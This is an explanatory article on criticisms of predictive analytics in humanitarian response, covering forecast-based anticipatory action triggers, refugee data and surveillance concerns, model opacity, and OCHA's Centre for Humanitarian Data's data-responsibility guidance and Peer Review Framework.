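# Criticism of predictive analytics in humanitarian response, and how the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data answers it

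## How humanitarian agencies use forecasts, and the Centre's part in it

Predictive analytics is the use of past and current data to estimate a future event or need. In humanitarian work, the event may be a drought, a flood, a typhoon or a cholera outbreak, and the need may be the number of people who will go hungry or leave their homes in the coming year. Aid agencies have long planned around rough expectations of this kind, and many of these now come from statistical models, some of which use machine learning. Agencies have also begun to release money when a forecast passes an agreed level, before the disaster arrives. The practice is still small but growing. According to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), agencies made 146 such releases in 54 countries in 2025, worth almost $120 million.

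The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) works with forecasts through its Centre for Humanitarian Data in The Hague ("the Centre"). The Centre helps arrange payments based on forecasts and writes standards for the data and models that other organisations use.

### Forecasting events and scoring people

Critics of humanitarian prediction often discuss forecasts of hazards and population movements together with tools that personalise services and allocate resources. *Humanitarian AI* (Spencer, 2021), for example, covers both in the same survey. The two differ in what they predict and in the data they need.

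Forecasts of events or totals describe a place, such as the chance that a river will pass its danger level within ten days. The Danish Refugee Council's displacement forecasts, for example, estimate the number of displaced people in a country next year. Such forecasts typically use rainfall, river flow, storm tracks and past national figures. Scoring systems instead rank individuals or households by estimated poverty or need so that an agency can decide who receives aid, which requires data about each of them. Aiken and co-authors published a method of this kind in *Nature* in 2022, using machine learning and phone data to target humanitarian aid.

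Different uses of prediction raise different criticisms. A typhoon forecast doesn't require anyone's name, so objections about consent or leaked records barely apply. If the forecast is wrong, a whole district may get help it didn't need or wait for help it did, so the main concerns are how often this happens, who chose the threshold and whether outsiders can check the model. A wrong household score affects one household, which may never learn why it got nothing, so the main concerns are privacy, discrimination and the chance to appeal. Hazard forecasts and household scoring should therefore be judged separately. Displacement forecasts are harder to classify because they contain no names, but a government that wants to keep refugees out could use one.

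A single programme can also involve both decisions. It uses a forecast to decide when and where the money goes, and a list, which may or may not come from a model, to decide who gets it.

### Trigger, plan and finance

Anticipatory action is aid that agencies plan and finance in advance and release on the basis of a forecast, before a shock hits. It has three parts. The trigger is the forecast threshold that releases the money and starts the work. The action plan sets out which agency does what, such as paying out cash, handing out water purification tablets or helping people to evacuate. The finance is already in place, so agencies don't have to appeal to donors as the shock approaches. In OCHA's programme, much of it comes from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which is funded by voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. CERF (2025) adds learning as a fourth part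 and reserves the method for shocks so severe that they occur about once in three to five years. Payment can be very fast. In October 2025, the plan for Cuba took effect within four minutes of the forecast for Hurricane Melissa reaching the threshold.

Poirier (2021) argues in *Detecting Dry Spells in Malawi*, an account of the Centre's work there, that an automatic trigger based on a number fixed in advance leaves less room for subjective and divergent judgements about when to act than having experts look at each forecast as it comes.

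Under the Philippine typhoon framework, for example, anticipatory action begins if there is over 50 percent probability that a typhoon will damage 80,000 houses in a given area, according to Seth Caldwell's review of conflict forecasting for the Centre for Humanitarian Data. The European weather centre ECMWF issues an ensemble, which is many runs of the same forecast with slightly different storm tracks and wind speeds. A model from 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross, then estimates how many houses the storm would destroy across those runs, and the spread of the estimates gives the probability. The model relies on records of housing damage from earlier typhoons, which the Centre describes as foundational for it.

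Caldwell's version simplifies the rule. OCHA's *Philippines* gives the full rule for 2021–22, in which the required probability ranged from 50 percent for 80,000 totally damaged houses to 95 percent for at least 5,000. The forecast had to meet the rule at least 72 hours before landfall, and an earlier "readiness" trigger, four to seven days ahead, gave agencies time to prepare. Up to $7.5 million was available for about 270,000 people in two regions.

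OCHA has since revised the design. Under its *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025), each of three regions has its own set of thresholds, and a further trigger lets agencies act on a super typhoon even if the forecast did not meet the thresholds in time. The framework was activated on 6 November 2025 for Super Typhoon Fung-wong, and CERF released $5.95 million for more than 400,000 people. The framework covers only the regions written into it, however, and WFP, the UN's World Food Programme, sent aid ahead of the same storm to three exposed provinces outside them.

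Any yes-or-no trigger has four possible outcomes:

| | The shock happens | The shock does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger reached** | Correct activation: aid goes out ahead of the shock | False positive, or false alarm: money goes out and no shock follows |
| **Trigger not reached** | False negative, or miss: people get no early aid | Correct inaction: the money stays in reserve |

No agency can eliminate false alarms. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) gives the example of a trigger set at a 75 percent probability. If the probabilities are reliable, one activation in four will be a false alarm. With a threshold of 50 percent, as many as half could be. An agency can require a higher probability before it acts, but it will then miss more shocks or have to wait for a later forecast, which reduces lead time, the time between a forecast and the event. For cyclones,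 lead time is often only two or three days.

Whether a threshold is sensible therefore depends on the consequences of each of the four outcomes. Agencies try to limit the waste from a false alarm by choosing no-regrets activities, meaning aid that is useful even if the shock does not come. OCHA's *Acting Ahead of Epidemics* (2026) includes this among its criteria for choosing activities. Thompson and Gibbins also separate two sources of error: the probabilities may be right and the less likely outcome may happen anyway, or the probabilities may be wrong. Distinguishing the two requires a record of many forecasts, because a single false alarm is consistent with either.

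### The Centre's two roles

OCHA manages the Centre, which began with money from the Dutch foreign ministry and the City of The Hague. The Centre's entry on the Agenda for Humanity site, which tracked humanitarian initiatives until 2020, lists four areas of work: data services, data literacy, data policy and predictive analytics. The predictive work grew out of experiments with models that the Centre's fellows piloted for Somalia and South Sudan in 2018 and 2019. In April 2019, over a dozen partners met at a workshop to compare their work. That autumn the Centre announced that prediction would be a core part of its work, with three areas of focus: building and supporting models, assuring their quality, and forming a community of modellers, researchers and aid workers through events and training. The criticisms of prediction mainly concern the first two.

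The Centre mostly works with forecasts that other bodies produce. According to its *What is anticipatory action?*, the Centre's staff analyse past disasters, assess the available models, design the trigger and translate between forecasters and the people who decide on aid. Sometimes the data or evidence cannot support a trigger. In Malawi, the available data could not capture the tiny amounts of rain that defined a dry spell, and Caldwell's review found too little evidence to let conflict models alone trigger aid.

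The Centre publishes guidance on data responsibility, meaning the safe, ethical and effective management of data. It also runs the Peer Review Framework, a voluntary procedure in which outside experts examine a model. The Centre therefore helps to produce forecasts and also sets terms on which others judge them.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data puts CERF's releases on these triggers since 2020 at over $100 million. By a newer count, CERF had disbursed $147 million in 15 countries by 15 November 2025, for 6.1 million people, a number that includes planned figures for projects still running. CERF's *Facts and Figures*, dated 9 December 2025, gives the same total. The total has very probably grown since, because a strong El Niño, the Pacific warming that shifts rainfall around the world, developed in 2026. OCHA's *El Niño 2026–2027* (2026) reports that by June $60 million had been pre-arranged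 for it and $17.4 million disbursed. In October the UN released another $50 million, according to Arete News' *U.N. releases $50M as extreme El Niño threatens 50M with hunger* (2026).

Only part of this is the Centre's work. According to OCHA's guidance on epidemics, the country concerned leads the setting of triggers, with technical support from the Centre, and Guatemala's drought trigger relies on official national forecasts. The total is a better measure of how much now depends on well-made triggers than of the Centre's contribution. That dependence is increasing. CERF had about $48 million pre-arranged for anticipatory action in 2020 and some $125 million by the end of 2025, while its projected annual income fell from $624 million to around $410 million. In November 2026 OCHA and two other UN agencies launched an insurance programme that could add up to $40 million when several disasters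 threaten at once, according to allAfrica's *UN Launches Insurance Safety Net to Help Protect Families Before Disasters Strike* (2026).

### Cash before the flood in Bangladesh

The case for prediction is that help can do more before a flood than after it. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) examines one large attempt to act early, along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. On 4 July forecasts showed a more than 50 percent chance of a flow seen about once in five years, and WFP began phoning poor households to check their details. On 11 July the predicted water level crossed the second trigger, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. From 14 July WFP sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each by mobile phone, enough for about two weeks of food. This was about $53 at the rate used in *Effects of anticipatory humanitarian cash assistance to households*,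 a separate study of Red Crescent payments before the same flood. The money arrived on average seven days before the water peaked locally, whereas in 2019 CERF-funded cash had reached people 100 days after the peak.

To save time, WFP paid through a single mobile money company, bKash. Households on the same lists without a working bKash account received nothing, and they became the comparison group. The forecast determined when WFP sent the money, but whether a listed household received it depended largely on having an account. The researchers surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded, by telephone, 10 to 12 weeks later.

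Among the excluded households, 80 percent reported that their children had eaten at least three meals the day before, and the share was 4 percentage points higher among the paid households. Life satisfaction, on a scale up to ten, averaged 2.0 in the excluded group and 0.4 points more in the paid group. The paid households had also prepared more and lost somewhat less. They were 23 percent more likely to have moved livestock to safety, which 17 percent of the excluded households had done. The largest difference comes from a smaller survey five months after the flood. In it, 29 percent of the excluded households recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without eating while the water was high, and this was 62 percent less common among the paid households. By the time of that survey, the gaps in children's meals and life satisfaction had closed, although adults in the paid group were eating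 better.

The sum and the gains were both modest, and the study has limits. WFP did not assign the cash at random, and nobody had surveyed the households before the flood. The paid group had slightly more schooling, and people with a working account may differ in ways the survey could not detect. The main welfare results held among respondents with no schooling, and among households paid on the first day, who had no time to reactivate a dormant account. OCHA was one of the study's two funders, and the Centre collaborated on the study's satellite estimates of flooding.

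Pople and colleagues compare early cash with no cash, so they cannot show that cash sent on a forecast works better than cash sent quickly after the flood arrives. Their evidence that timing mattered is indirect. The strongest evidence concerns livestock, since a family cannot use money that comes after the flood to move its animals beforehand. In a 2024 draft they highlighted the effect of acting even one day earlier, but in the final version that result is not statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes at once, and they call it exploratory. They also stress that river forecasts in Bangladesh are unusually accurate because of decades of investment and favourable geography. The benefits are smaller where forecasts are less accurate.

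The study supports the fairly narrow claim that acting on a forecast can spare people some hunger and some losses when the river is predictable and agencies have a list of poor households and a quick way to pay them. Critics of humanitarian prediction are mostly concerned with other conditions. They argue that the demand for data extends surveillance over people in crisis, and that forecasts of where refugees will go can be used against them. They object that the people affected, and often the aid workers, cannot see how a model reaches its result. They also argue that agencies trust forecasts more than the forecasts' record justifies.

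## Surveillance and harm to refugees

Critics who describe humanitarian prediction as surveillance broadly argue that forecasts need data, that people who depend on aid for food and shelter can't freely refuse to give it, and that states and companies may obtain it once an agency holds it. They conclude that more prediction means more exposure to harm, above all for people who have fled their own government. Good evidence supports parts of this argument, but most of it comes from registration and biometrics (the identification of people by fingerprint, face or iris), so claims about forecasting need separate evidence.

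Mirca Madianou, a media scholar at Goldsmiths, University of London, introduced the term technocolonialism in 2019 and developed it in a 2024 book. The term describes what happens when digital technology, the structures of humanitarian aid and commercial interests combine. In Madianou's account, companies test new technology and agencies get the figures their donors demand, while refugees bear the risks of experiments they did not choose. The urgency of an emergency serves to justify practices that people might question elsewhere. Madianou sees this as a continuation of colonial dependency, driven partly by datafication, which turns people, places and needs into data that institutions act on.

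Madianou objects to an imbalance of power, which encryption and tighter access rules would not correct, because refugees would still have little say over what agencies collect or build. Her main examples are biometric registration, partnerships with technology companies and apps designed at hackathons, so her criticism applies more closely to household scoring than to a typhoon trigger.

### How much personal data forecasts need

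The hazard projects in the Centre's *Briefing Note on Artificial Intelligence and the Humanitarian Sector* (2024) do not require a list of aid recipients. They include the Philippine typhoon model, work with Google on flood forecasts for Nigeria, and research into satellite tools that detect destroyed houses or lost crops.

In the same note, however, the Centre concedes that wider use of AI "risks incentivising data collection", which could make people in need more vulnerable. It also warns that AI systems take in so much varied data that screening it for consent and sensitivity is hard, and that places with plenty of data already attract more of the sector's attention. An agency in a poorly documented region therefore has a reason to collect more data, even if no existing model needs it. The critics are right that this incentive exists, but the Centre does not estimate how much extra collection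 has resulted.

A forecast that needs no personal data can also prompt an agency to collect some. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum in which UN agencies and other large aid organisations agree common policy, gives an invented example in *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023). An agency expects election violence to drive a persecuted group across a border and into a refugee camp. Before the group arrives, the agency asks for emergency money to add iris scans to its registration system, so that only registered households can collect relief goods.

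### Consent from people who depend on aid

Refugees often have to disclose a great deal about themselves before they receive protection. Registration may cover religion, sexual orientation, military service, torture and rape, according to *Utilising AI and Emerging Technologies in Humanitarian Operations* (Gilbert, 2025), a paper in a research series of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Reception centres around the world now routinely take biometric data as well. Gilbert argues that agencies should collect only what protection requires, and that people should be able to refuse or change their minds later.

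Refugees who refuse a biometric scan can lose aid. Lyamuya (2024), in *Humanitarian Innovation in Forced Displacement*, recounts how UNHCR began testing iris recognition in the early 2000s on Afghans returning from Pakistan, to detect fraudulent claims for a one-time return payment. By 2007, UNHCR required every returning Afghan who wanted help with travel and reintegration to have the scan.

IASC accepts that aid organisations cannot always rely on consent, which it treats as one of several legal grounds for handling personal data. It holds that people keep the right to know what happens to their data and to object, whatever the ground. In its example of iris scans, the agency concludes that the scans are proportionate to their purpose. Because it cannot base them on consent, it must set up a procedure for objections. It must also consider that the national authorities may press it to hand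 over the entire camp's biometrics.

Critics and the bodies that write the standards therefore largely agree that consent is weak under these conditions, but they disagree about what an agency should do next. IASC deserves credit for being candid about the problem. A consent form doesn't protect people who have no real choice but to sign it, and an agency that waited for free consent might register very few people in an emergency. But objecting does little to protect people if the agency that wants the scan also decides whether to accept their objection.

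### The Rohingya data

The best-known case of aid data reaching a hostile state concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority who fled Myanmar for Bangladesh in large numbers in 2017. UNHCR registered the refugees together with the Bangladeshi government, which gave their details to Myanmar so that officials there could check who might return. In June 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that UNHCR had shared the refugees' data without their informed consent.

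UNHCR denied wrongdoing, saying that staff had asked families separately whether they agreed to their data going to Myanmar, and that those who refused would receive the same aid. The dispute was about what the refugees had understood and agreed to. Neither side denied that their data had gone to the state they had fled. Gilbert cites the case to warn that data held by aid agencies may not be secure from either the country of asylum or the country of nationality.

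This case involved no forecasting. It supports the part of the critics' argument that agencies might most like to dispute, that data can pass from an aid programme to a persecuting government, but it doesn't show whether prediction makes this more likely. A model that scored refugee households would probably draw on registers like these and share their risks.

There is less evidence about companies. In 2019 WFP signed a $45 million partnership with Palantir, an American software firm known for its work with intelligence and immigration authorities. Civil society groups protested because the terms were unclear and outsiders could not tell whether Palantir would see data on the roughly 90 million people WFP served each year. The groups showed that the partnership lacked transparency, but not that Palantir misused anyone's data.

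Gilbert mentions a case closer to Madianou's charge of experimentation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that developers had tested phone-tracking technology on data from refugees who came to Europe in 2015, with no provision for consent, and that governments considered such technology for tracking Covid-19 in 2020. Refugees did serve here as test subjects for a product with other uses, although tracking phones is different from forecasting a drought.

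### A forecast that helps to close a border

If UNHCR forecasts that several thousand people will reach a border next month, it can send tents and food, but a government can use the same forecast to send soldiers, even if it contains no names.

UNHCR's Innovation Service set up Project Jetson as an experiment in forecasting refugee movements to and across borders. For Somalia, where the project began, the model used regional figures such as past displacement, violence, rainfall and market prices. Lyamuya warns that host governments could use such forecasts to extend their reach and make it harder for asylum seekers to cross a border, let alone obtain asylum.

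UNHCR tested Jetson on figures about population movements and did not assign people to different treatments, so calling it an experiment on refugees can overstate what it involved. Whether refugees bore any risk depends on who saw the forecasts and what they did with them. Lyamuya worked from public reports, policy documents and UNHCR's promotional material, and gives no instance of a government using a Jetson forecast against refugees. The article is more informative about why UNHCR's innovation team regarded its projects as safe. The agency's own staff ran them, whereas earlier biometric work had relied on private companies. That might reassure someone worried about Palantir, but a border ministry can still obtain a forecast made in-house.

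The border argument therefore rests on a risk, which deserves some weight because the harm could be severe and outsiders would struggle to trace a border closure to a particular forecast. But a government that wants to keep refugees out has its own police and intelligence reports, and may learn little from an aid agency. Much depends on how detailed the forecast is. A monthly forecast for one crossing could be very useful in deciding where to post guards, while an estimate of next year's national total is of little use. The Danish Refugee Council publishes national totals and chooses not to forecast where displaced people will go.

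Gilbert points out that anyone who combines phone locations with freely available satellite images can also track the movement of large numbers of people. Information that identifies no individual may still reveal where a persecuted group has settled and lead to another attack. Gilbert concludes that privacy in a humanitarian crisis belongs partly to groups, which is a problem for safeguards based on each person's name and consent.

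### The Centre's rules on data

The Centre's main reply to these criticisms is its guidance on data responsibility. The Centre, UNHCR and the International Organization for Migration led the group that prepared the IASC's *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2021). The Danish Refugee Council joined them in leading the 2023 revision.

IASC sets out twelve principles. Under the one on purpose, necessity and proportionality, organisations should have a clearly defined reason for managing data and limit themselves to what that reason requires. Another covers retention: organisations should keep sensitive data only as long as the purpose or the law requires, then destroy it so that nobody can retrieve it. There are also principles on security, transparency, human rights and the participation of affected people. A set of recommended actions turns the principles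 into practice, and these bear most directly on surveillance:

| Action | What organisations should do |
|---|---|
| Data management registry | List who manages which data in a response, and publish a version of the list |
| Data impact assessment | Weigh the benefits and harms of any activity that uses sensitive data; redesign or stop it if the likely harms are greater |
| Information sharing protocol | Agree how sensitive each type of data is in that country, and how to share it |
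| Data sharing agreement | Set terms for passing on personal data or sensitive non-personal data |
| Incident management | Record leaks and other incidents, and give the people affected a route to redress |

The guidance is strongest on non-personal data. The IASC defines data as sensitive if disclosing it would probably harm a person, a group or an agency's ability to work. Data that names nobody can therefore be sensitive, such as data that identifies a group by its ethnicity, religion or location. Sensitivity also depends on the setting. The Centre's *OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* (2021) give the example of a list of medical facilities, which is usually harmless after a natural disaster but can endanger patients and staff in a war.

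The IASC's guidance covers "displacement patterns and forecasts", so agencies can classify a forecast like Jetson's as sensitive and restrict who receives it, even though it contains no personal data. This answers the border argument better than a privacy rule limited to named individuals could. The Centre also uses an ethical matrix to have reviewers consider consent and re-identification when they examine a model.

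Agencies in each country draw up the sensitivity classification together, with OCHA's support, as part of the information sharing protocol. They review it as conditions change. The *Syria Information Sharing Protocol* (2025), for example, provides for a review every two years and an additional revision before the end of 2025. IASC recommends consulting local authorities on these protocols "as appropriate". Where the authorities are the likely source of harm, agencies would have to decide how much to tell them about the data they want to withhold.

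The January 2025 edition of the Centre's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* sets a minimum standard across OCHA. It covers operational data that OCHA manages, and data that other organisations manage within activities OCHA coordinates, such as joint needs assessments. The revision incorporates IASC's 2023 changes, simplifies the templates and explains how OCHA should comply with the data protection policy that the United Nations (2024) adopted for its Secretariat. These rules matter because OCHA mostly combines data from other agencies for general use. In the 2021 edition, the Centre recognised that this could make OCHA a channel for sensitive data that others had collected.

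In February 2025 the Centre also issued a working draft, *Data Responsibility in Rapid Scale Down or Closure of Operations*, on what to do with data when an agency leaves. An office that closes may leave behind years of records about people who still live under the same government. IASC had already illustrated the problem with a fictional country where aid is shrinking after a decade of crisis. In that example, the agency leading one sector lists its data and decides which non-personal datasets to hand over, keep or destroy. Each organisation decides whether to keep the personal data it collected. Giving personal data to the government would probably require an impact assessment and telling the people concerned.

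### Where the guidance stops

Enforcement is weak. IASC states that its principles are not a compliance standard, and organisations assess their own progress. It also lists a lack of accountability mechanisms among the sector's problems. The Centre reports that humanitarians in 21 countries have adopted at least one of the recommended actions, most often an information sharing protocol. The guidance has spread, but one action is enough for a country to be counted, and having a protocol does not prove that agencies follow it. Where a principle conflicts with an organisation's legal obligations, the law prevails. UN agencies have immunities from national law, but local charities generally do not, so a host government may have a lawful way to demand the charities' data.

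OCHA's own Guidelines are firmer, but they leave out much of what critics of refugee surveillance object to. UNHCR, not OCHA, coordinates the response to refugees, and both the Rohingya registration and Project Jetson were UNHCR's. They would ordinarily fall under UNHCR's data policy and IASC's voluntary guidance rather than OCHA's minimum standard. The Centre helped write the IASC guidance but cannot make UNHCR or a government follow it.

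Under the guidance, organisations should stop an activity whose likely harms outweigh its benefits, which can mean not collecting data at all. But the organisation proposing the activity usually weighs the harms and benefits itself, and it has to involve affected people only where this is feasible.

In another of IASC's invented examples, an armed faction that controls part of a country demands monthly lists of aid recipients and stops convoys at checkpoints. The agencies assess the impact, then share the personal data to keep their access and avoid endangering their staff. They notify the recipients and adopt safeguards against misuse by the faction. That may be the right decision if people would otherwise go hungry. But agencies have little power to enforce safeguards once an armed group has the list, so the only dependable protection is to collect less data beforehand.

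Gilbert argues that such decisions should rest on human rights law and the humanitarian principles, and that states, aid agencies and the technology industry are obliged to include displaced people in the design, development and use of these systems. Under the IASC's guidance, participation depends on whether "the operational context permits". Gilbert adds that a state may suspend some rights in an emergency only for as long as the emergency lasts, but technology can build in restrictions that outlast it. For instance, a biometric database set up for one crisis may still exist years later.

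This approach also has an enforcement problem, since accountability may depend on which treaties the countries involved have ratified. Gilbert regards the use of these technologies as unavoidable and looks for ways to constrain it, but Madianou's critique casts doubt on that position. Still, unlike a data sharing agreement between two agencies, a right to take part in designing a system would address the power imbalance Madianou describes.

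## Opacity, and what the Centre's peer review reveals

People need to know how a system works to help design it or contest its results. In its 2024 briefing note on AI, the Centre accepts that opacity may limit accountability, but "opacity" covers three problems that need different remedies.

A model can be opaque because it is complex. Some machine-learning models combine thousands of adjustable values, and even their developers can't explain in ordinary terms why a model gave a particular result. A simple model can also be opaque if its developers haven't recorded which data they used or why they chose a certain threshold, because other experts then can't check it. Even a simple, well-documented model is opaque to the people whose aid depends on it if nobody has explained it to them.

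Debate about AI tends to concentrate on complexity. The evidence from humanitarian work mostly concerns poor documentation and missing explanations.

### A simple score that nobody explained

*Quantifying Vulnerability*, Firoz's ethnography of aid workers who assessed Syrian refugees in Lebanon and Jordan, examines the Lebanese system in detail. In 2013 UNHCR, WFP and UNICEF launched a survey of a sample of refugees in Lebanon, from which they derived a formula for ranking households from low to severe vulnerability. The scores helped determine who received food vouchers, cash or shelter repairs.

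Firoz describes a scene, assembled from several visits on the same day, in which an aid worker asks a Syrian man how he is. The man answers "good", and the aid worker gives the household five out of five for dignity. The aid worker also scores the family's safety and privacy without asking about either, and says he doesn't know what his managers do with the data.

The arithmetic was simple. An employee of the charity Action Against Hunger described the food questions as a string of ones and zeros that produced a score. She objected that WFP treated sugar as a luxury, so families who bought it for their tea, as Syrians commonly do, could look better off than they were. A refugee could have made the same objection, but would first have needed to see how the score worked.

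When WFP ran short of money in 2015, it stopped giving food vouchers to more than 125,000 refugees between August and September without reassessing them. Families learned by text message that their support would end, but not why. Staff on Action Against Hunger's hotline couldn't explain the decisions either, because WFP made them and partner organisations did not always have permission to see the formulas.

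An opaque score can still be accurate. An information officer at Medair, another aid organisation, regularly compared UNHCR's results with her team's own scoring and rarely found a discrepancy. An explanation would have helped families to spot mistakes, but it would not have replaced the missing money. Families also needed somewhere to appeal, and Firoz found nowhere. WFP set up a complaints mechanism in 2018, although Firoz could not establish how seriously it took requests to rejoin the programme.

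Specialists may also see only part of a system. *Prediction and data curation in digital humanitarianism* (2025), an article in *Big Data & Society*, examines the professionals who create and maintain the datasets agencies use for current and future crises. It describes a fragmented chain of work among people with very unequal expertise. If one group collects the figures, another cleans them and a third builds the model, there may be nobody who can explain the whole system.

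Vinck and Pham (2026) propose the most demanding remedy in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*. They object that AI lends authority to outputs that people in crises "cannot inspect or contest". Where a system helps to determine who gets aid, they want agencies to use it only if people can appeal its decisions and staff have clear authority to reverse them. Reviewers must also have records of the system's inputs and outputs, and understand its limits. Their short commentary relies mostly on other people's studies, but the Lebanese case shows why an appeal matters.

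Their test suits household scores better than drought triggers, because a drought trigger doesn't reject any particular family. But a framework can leave out a region much as a formula leaves out a household, and people in that region may have nobody to ask why.

### The five steps of a review

The Centre's main answer to opacity is the Peer Review Framework. Dani Poole drafted it as a fellow at the Centre in the summer of 2019, after interviewing more than 20 data scientists, researchers, ethicists and decision-makers. They spoke of the need to carefully assess a model's ethics and its usefulness for decisions, rather than carry out the more common technical review.

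An organisation that submits a model is the "client", and may have built the model or may only plan to use it. A member of the Centre's predictive analytics team acts as moderator, finding the reviewers and passing questions between them and the client. The review now has five steps:

| Step | Who does the work | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Model submission | Client | Model card: the model's purpose, how the client built and tested it, and whether it is ready for use |
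| Technical review | Outside expert in data science or statistics | Model evaluation matrix: strengths, weaknesses and recommendations |
| Implementation plan | Client | Account of the actions that the model will trigger or inform |
| Ethical review | Outside expert in humanitarian ethics | Ethical matrix: who could suffer from which failure, with recommendations |
| Final report | Moderator, with the reviewers | Model report: summary of both reviews |

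The draft, *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2019), had only three steps. The Centre checked whether a model was ready, three experts reviewed it for technical quality, ethics and humanitarian relevance, and the moderator compiled the results. After trying this on models from 510 and the Danish Refugee Council, the Centre concluded that it had focused too much on technical documentation and risked missing issues that mattered to decision-makers. The March 2020 version introduced the five steps, standard templates and detailed instructions for the ethical review.

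The peer review no longer has a separate relevance reviewer. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Call for Reviewers* seeks only technical and ethical experts, and the technical reviewer now also comments on whether the model is ready for use. The Centre updated the Framework again in May 2021, and reviews since then have followed the same five steps.

Peer review of a model that is still exploratory stops after the technical review, as it did for the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model in 2020. The Centre reasons that nobody can judge the ethics of actions the client has not yet defined. But a displacement forecast may be open to misuse as soon as its developers publish it, whether or not an aid agency has planned how to act on it.

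### How the ethical matrix works

The ethical matrix comes from Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and the Centre adapted it with her guidance. The 2019 template has a row for each group with a stake in the model, including the affected population, the host government, donors and the modeller. The columns are possible failures, such as false positives, bias and "gaming", in which someone manipulates the data to get a certain result. The reviewer rates each combination as good, worrisome or bad. Since 2020 the reviewer has also had to recommend how to deal with the most serious problems.

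OCHA's *Model Report* (2023) on a drought trigger in Niger shows what reviewers enter:

| Group | Failure | Reviewer's concern | Reviewer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected community | False negative | People do not get aid in time | The more serious error; OCHA should keep checking the forecasts against observed rainfall |
| Donors | False positive | Wasted money could weaken confidence and end the scheme | More tolerable, because the activities help even without a drought |
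| People whose data a later version might use | Exposure of identities | Someone could gain access to the data and cause harm | Little concern now, because the trigger uses no personal data; OCHA should reassess if that changes |

The matrix is useful because a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the people affected by different errors, and those harmed by a miss are rarely those who answer for a false alarm. In *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, Poirier mentions a list of 17 potential issues that helps reviewers notice failures a modeller might not consider.

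Under the 2019 draft, however, the reviewer, an outside expert, completes the matrix with the organisation behind the model, including the row for the affected population. A careful reviewer may guess people's concerns correctly, but those people do not learn anything about the model.

### The drought trigger in Burkina Faso

OCHA's *Model Report* (2022) on Burkina Faso covers a model that the Centre's own predictive analytics team developed. The model uses seasonal rainfall forecasts from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University. The trigger releases money if the forecasts show a high enough probability of below-average rain over a large enough area. The team completed its model card in May 2022. An expert from the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre finished the technical review in July, and an expert from DFID, Britain's former aid ministry, completed the ethical matrix in November.

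The technical reviewer found the model simple, scalable and ready for a pilot, and found that the team had communicated its uncertainty clearly. Despite the model's simplicity, the reviewer could not see why the trigger required below-average rain over at least 10 percent of the area, and asked for the exact thresholds at each lead time.

The ethical review was more critical. It found no information on how outsiders could learn how the model worked or why the trigger had or hadn't released money. The implementation plan barely mentioned affected communities, local organisations or local authorities in the design. The reviewer recommended that OCHA explain the model to all of them.

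The documents also did not explain why OCHA had chosen the four regions. The selection excluded Est, which others had identified as high-risk on several counts, including food insecurity, but included Boucle du Mouhoun. OCHA may have had a good reason, such as limits on where agencies could work safely. Without a written explanation, nobody in Est could tell whether OCHA had left the region out deliberately or by oversight.

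The reviewer then noted that Burkina Faso's humanitarian response plan was severely underfunded, and that it was unclear whether the pilot diverted funds from more urgent needs. The reviewer wanted OCHA to discuss what $15 million could achieve elsewhere in the region or the world, and how that compared with the no-regrets activities. A full analysis of risks, harms and benefits was also missing. Inspecting the code would not have raised these questions, because they concern whether to have a drought trigger at all.

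Finally, the framework specified no way for a person to stop the trigger, although *Evaluation Report of OCHA's Anticipatory Action Trigger* (2021), which assessed the trigger in Ethiopia, had recommended one. That report had also described the Ethiopian design process as top-down and largely driven by OCHA, and had called for national stakeholders to be more involved. The Burkina Faso review repeated at least two criticisms that OCHA had received more than a year before.

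The drawback of a stop mechanism is that an official may use it to halt a payment under political pressure. Poirier argued for an automatic trigger in Malawi because it leaves less room for subjective judgement. OCHA could reduce the risk by publishing the grounds for a halt in advance, such as a known error in the data or fighting that would make deliveries dangerous.

### How independent the reviews are

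In Burkina Faso the Centre built the model, organised the review and invited feedback on the process. The Framework bars reviewers from assessing their own organisation's models or any others where they have a potential conflict of interest. That protects the reviewers' independence, but the moderator, who chooses them and helps write the final report, comes from the team that built the model.

The Centre may have had other ties to its reviewers. Its *OCHA-Bucky*, a 2020 account of its Covid-19 model, thanks the British government for supporting its predictive work, and the ethical reviewer came from a British ministry. There is no sign that this softened the ethical review, which was the harsher of the two. OCHA also published findings that embarrassed it, which is good evidence that the procedure can produce honest criticism. A review run by another body would be more reassuring.

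The same question comes up often. At least eleven model reports are public, and six of them concern triggers for OCHA's own frameworks in Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Chad, Nepal, Niger and the Philippines (where 510 built the model). Until January 2026, OCHA also coordinated INFORM, the group behind a global index of crisis risk that the Centre reviewed in 2023.

### A voluntary procedure

No agency has to submit a model, and OCHA doesn't wait for a review before it uses one. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, OCHA's Bangladesh framework released money in July 2020, but the model report on its flood trigger dates from June 2023. The Centre lists no model report for the Malawi trigger, although British government actuaries and the Centre for Disaster Protection evaluated it separately. Reviews also take longer than planned. The 2019 draft estimated that a review would take one to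 two months, but the Burkina Faso review took from May to December.

The reviewers are unpaid. *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), by the non-profit organisation Partnership on AI, points out that clients do not have to make the changes reviewers suggest, whereas authors often must for an academic journal. Partnership on AI had held four workshops with the Centre's staff to improve the Framework's documents. The staff said that clients might leave unflattering facts out of a model card, and that reviewers were unsure how much to do, for instance whether to run the code. The staff also wanted to involve reviewers earlier, while clients were still developing their models.

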